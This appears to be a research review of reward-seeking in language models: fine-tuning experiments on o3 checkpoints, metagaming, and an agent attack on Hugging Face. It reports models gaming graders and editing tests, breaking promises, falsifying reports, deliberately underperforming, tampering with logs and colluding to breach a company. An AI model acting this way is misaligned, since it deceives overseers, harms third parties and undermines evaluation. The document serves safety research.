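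Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI ran the study jointly with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They used four checkpoints, copies of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities. Unlike the o3 that the public used, these checkpoints had no safety training. But they came from a commercial training run, so they are better evidence about ordinary training than models that researchers deliberately taught to cheat.

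### Changing a belief without mentioning it in the prompt

The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. A capable model may recognise this as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. It may also disbelieve an odd claim, for example that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning:

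1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite style.
2. A language model turned each authority's side of this description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
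4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compared how often each copy used the style.

The authorities were the automated grader for OpenAI's coding tasks, users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. The documents describe what each authority rewards but never how AI models respond, so that a model could not simply imitate behaviour it had read about. The styles were chosen to be harmless: single or double quotation marks, two ways of handling errors, and two ways of building a list (a one-line "comprehension" or a loop).

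An earlier version of the method described only one authority, and it failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, and used them because it concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model that aims only to please users might adopt the grader's style because it infers that users like it too.

Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences can show which of them influences a model more. Suppose a model's logit for using a comprehension is *g* times the grader's preference plus *u* times the users' preference, where each preference is +1 for comprehensions and −1 for loops. If the documents mention only the grader and the model assumes that users agree, switching the grader's preference from loops to comprehensions changes the logit by 2(*g* + *u*). A model with *g* = 1 and *u* = 0 then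 gives the same result as one with *g* = 0 and *u* = 1. If users want the opposite of what the grader wants, the change is 2(*g* − *u*), which is positive for the first model and negative for the second. This measures the grader's influence only relative to the users', so a model with *g* = 3 and *u* = 3 would score zero even though the grader's preference has a large weight.

Højmark and colleagues report this change as a difference in log-odds:

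gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it, and p₂ is how often it does so when the other authority prefers it. A gap of 1 means that the odds of using the style are about 2.7 times as high when the grader prefers it. Differences in percentages would understate the effect for a style that the model almost always or almost never uses, because rates near 0% or 100% change little even when the odds change a lot.

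### Testing the method on models with known targets

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with openly available weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they prompted the model to side with one authority in tasks where the three disagreed, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then rewrote the model's reasoning in those runs so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own aim, and fine-tuned the model on the edited runs.

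On short Python problems, the method identified the right target for all three versions. For example, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when the preferences were reversed.

On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The original gpt-oss-120b had also favoured the grader, and the training moved it towards users on all four sets. The method therefore detected the direction of the change but would have misidentified the strongest influence on the trained model. This is a reason to trust comparisons between checkpoints more than a result from any single model.

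The method also partly measures which preference the model recalls. After fine-tuning on both sets of documents, the version trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly recalled what EU law preferred only 27% of the time. When Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned it on the EU documents alone, it recalled this every time. The model could therefore learn the fact, but the leadership's competing preference interfered with recall.

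### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each of the four o3 checkpoints, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets placed the code in a scenario with something at stake, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but in this part of the study they assessed only the code's style.

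Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, which helps to rule out the possibility that the gap between the grader and users grew because users had lost influence. In that case, users should also have lost influence relative to EU law, but if anything they gained slightly.

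The increase was clearest on the short Python problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise, and uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises. In a set built around ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew. Shard theory would predict this unevenness. Højmark and colleagues also suggest that the models may simply have recalled the documents less often in some tasks.

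They estimated a probability of 1.000, to three decimal places, that each grader gap had grown on average across all 14 sets. This estimate accounts for the limited number of answers they sampled, but not for chance differences between fine-tuning runs, because they trained only one copy for each condition. They repeated one condition five times with a smaller model and an earlier version of the recipe, and the copies used comprehensions between 82% and 86% of the time. Those five copies shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more. All the checkpoints also come from one reinforcement learning run, so chance differences between such runs remain unmeasured.

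Another possible explanation is that later checkpoints recall the documents more often. Every checkpoint could identify the grader's preferences when asked directly. But among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning on the ten added sets of tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned a preference from the documents in about 11%, and the early one in about 1%. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the increase remained. This check is fairly weak because it left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten sets.

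The late checkpoint might also think of graders more because it had learned more about software, where tests and grading are associated with code. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is even more closely associated with code, but they have not run this experiment.

### Keeping a promise

They then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model needed a file-editing tool to complete its task, but could get the necessary rights only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model made the promise and then broke it, and an odds ratio calculated from these rounded figures.

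| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the checkpoint had before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made the model more honest, whatever it believed about the grader, because they discussed honesty and promises at length. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

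The late checkpoint had also often broken the promise before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task left that rate about the same, while documents in which the grader rewarded keeping the promise cut it to 9%, as one would expect if the checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. Its honesty in the second case isn't reassuring either, because the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished, and the checkpoint again did what the grader rewarded.

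In a second test, the model could avoid penalties by falsifying regulatory reports. The result was similar, with a small difference at the early checkpoint and a much larger one at the late checkpoint. In one published example from the promise test, the late checkpoint mentioned the leadership's demand for honesty, reasoned that the grader would run tests that an honest answer would fail, and broke its promise. Højmark and colleagues say they picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

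### A cheaper test that disagrees

Højmark and colleagues also ran the simpler test that states the conflicting preferences in the prompt, and did not find the same increase. When the preferences were in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint favoured the grader more than the late one did. When they were in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users grew from 56 to 69 percentage points between the early and late checkpoints, but its advantage over OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48. Of five other tests that used no fine-tuning, two gave a higher score to the early checkpoint, two to the late one, and one was a tie.

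They think the prompt-based test is at fault, because the late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested and was worse at following instructions in general. Their results for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had received safety training, show how unstable this test can be. When the preferences were in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points over its two opponents. Adding a short label that hinted at a hidden purpose changed these figures to −9 and −5.

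This is a good reason to distrust the prompt-based test, but it doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because both methods had correctly identified preferences that the researchers had planted. Part of the case for the fine-tuning method is that it found the late checkpoint more reward-seeking, as the researchers expected, so that result can't also count as independent evidence that they were right. They also had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the results became reliable. The increase found in o3 is the best available measurement of its kind, but it needs to be replicated by people who fix the recipe in advance and use a different training run.

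### Models that had learned to cheat

The result for models trained to exploit tests is easier to interpret. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open model, by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues, who had no part in this training, used the same documents and settings as before.

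On the short Python problems, they measured how much more often each model used comprehensions when the grader preferred them than when its opponent did. Averaged over the three opponents, the difference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than one trick. Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi did and reasoned about it more openly.

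This fits the earlier argument that mistakenly rewarding an answer nobody wanted strengthens a model's pursuit of reward but not its obedience. However, Højmark and colleagues compared the cheating models only with the original models. Comparing them with a third version, trained on the same tasks but with tests it could not edit, would show how much of the change came from cheating and how much from ordinary practice at coding for a grader.

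### What models write about their graders

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of it is about grading. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, studies such reasoning in the same o3 training run. It defines metagaming as reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which o3 wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased in tests of ability. In one scenario it increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

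Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that, as far as OpenAI observed, successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments during this period. If OpenAI's monitoring was reliable, a model can come to think about graders a lot without often gaining from their mistakes. It may think about them because even a faultless grader checks details that the prompt leaves out, so guessing what it will check improves the score.

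Højmark and colleagues collect further examples from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

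Other evidence comes from the models' internal activity. In about 5% of a sample of Opus 4.8's training episodes, a monitor of this activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When researchers altered the activity that represented the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is direct evidence that the representation had been helping the model score well.

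A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. In one scenario, o3 filled in a survey about seeking power and then had to give a review board a copy of its answers. As training went on, it reasoned more and more about reward, but the rate at which it misbehaved ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 often went through several theories about what a scenario was testing, so no single sentence could be identified as the cause of its final choice. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned their graders' wishes in 30–32% of transcripts but appeared to act on them in 39–42%, so some of the influence probably went unmentioned.

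A model's explanation may also come after the decision. One participant in the online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* observed that o3 often seemed to look for an interpretation under which its developers really wanted a harmful action. This would resemble a model giving itself an inoculation prompt, and the participant wondered whether it explains why o3 never took on a hostile character. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had run some of the tests from the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues and found no misbehaviour. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical reply, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. That objection is weaker against the finding that o3 also searched its environment for a grader more often as training went on, because that finding is about the model's actions.

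### After safety training

Safety training changed o3 a great deal in some situations and very little in others. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the end of the ability-focused training with the released model:

| Scenario | Metagaming before release | Metagaming in released o3 | Misbehaviour before release | Misbehaviour in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
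| Underperforming on a test | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In a third scenario, an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. A model could produce the apparently successful figures for falsifying logs either because it had come to value honesty or because it had learned that graders of such scenarios reward honesty. It may also have stopped writing about graders while still taking them into account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet distinguish these possibilities.

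A reader discussing *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released o3 scored lower than the two earlier checkpoints, and suggested that safety training had at least masked a drive towards reward. The reader also quoted Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who had seen models reason more about the reward process when safety training was followed by further training focused on capabilities, but had not investigated this in depth.

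In ordinary use, metagaming appears to be rare. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures count only metagaming that the models wrote down.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the agents did and why. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

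About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked.

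The agents' persistence is stronger evidence than anything they wrote, because understanding the scorer would do little to help an agent that only wanted to solve the tasks. The written record was also partly unreliable, as the investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

Even so, the incident can't show how common such motives are. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so the 700 participants did not decide independently. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join, according to an excerpt quoted in the discussion of the investigators' report. In the same discussion, a reader criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms on the investigation. The agents were also taking part in an evaluation, where an agent may reasonably assume that its task is to get a high score.

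### Are these models reward optimisers?

Under Turner's 2022 definition, a reward optimiser must choose reliably between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. The promise test doesn't offer this choice. When the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise, it still completed its coding task, but it was dishonest with the supervisor. The tests of coding style don't offer the choice either, because the program works whichever style the model uses. The results show that models can favour what the grader rewards over what users and developers want. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that the models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense.

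One of the prompt-based tests comes closer. A user asks for an odd number, but the prompt includes a note that the grader rewards even ones. In one published example, the late checkpoint ignored the user and tried to satisfy the grader. But the researchers selected this example, and its prompt stated the reward. A single example also can't show that the model makes this choice reliably, which the definition requires.

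Turner later predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. To refute this, a system would have to meet three conditions. One is that its training is standard, and the o3 run comes close, since the model was not instructed to maximise reward and the documents added later contained no examples of models doing so. Another is that the system chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time, which remains untested. The 87% in the promise test exceeds that threshold, but it measures a different choice in a single kind of task.

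The remaining condition is that the system tries to influence the reward signal itself. Højmark and colleagues' main experiments gave their models no opportunity to do this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive a scorer and tamper with logs, which is much closer to what Turner described than hard-coding the answers to tests. But nobody has shown that these agents would choose reward over the task in a controlled comparison, or that ordinary training caused their behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among METR's open questions whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. This evidence does not refute Turner's prediction, but the incident makes it look less likely to hold.

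None of these findings shows whether a model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking terminal if approval is the model's final aim, and instrumental if approval serves another aim, such as avoiding changes to its values. Their measure includes both, because either kind of model will follow a grader it thinks is watching. An instrumental reward-seeker with harmful aims would be most dangerous once approval no longer had consequences.

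In one test, o3 learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, and the released version deliberately did badly in 10.8% of runs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that it was at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or abilities. The result hints that o3 was not simply aiming for high scores, since a model aiming only for a high score on the questions would have answered them correctly. However, a model that suspected a hidden grader might have guessed that the grader rewarded underperforming.

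Researchers could help separate the two kinds of reward-seeking by giving two copies of a model different beliefs about its scores. They could fine-tune one copy on documents in which the scores determine how developers will change the model, and the other on documents in which developers discard the scores. Both copies would also learn that the grader and the developers want different things. If only the first copy followed the grader, its reward-seeking would probably be instrumental. If both did, the model might value approval for its own sake, or it might be following a habit that had earned reward in training and no longer depended on any expected benefit.
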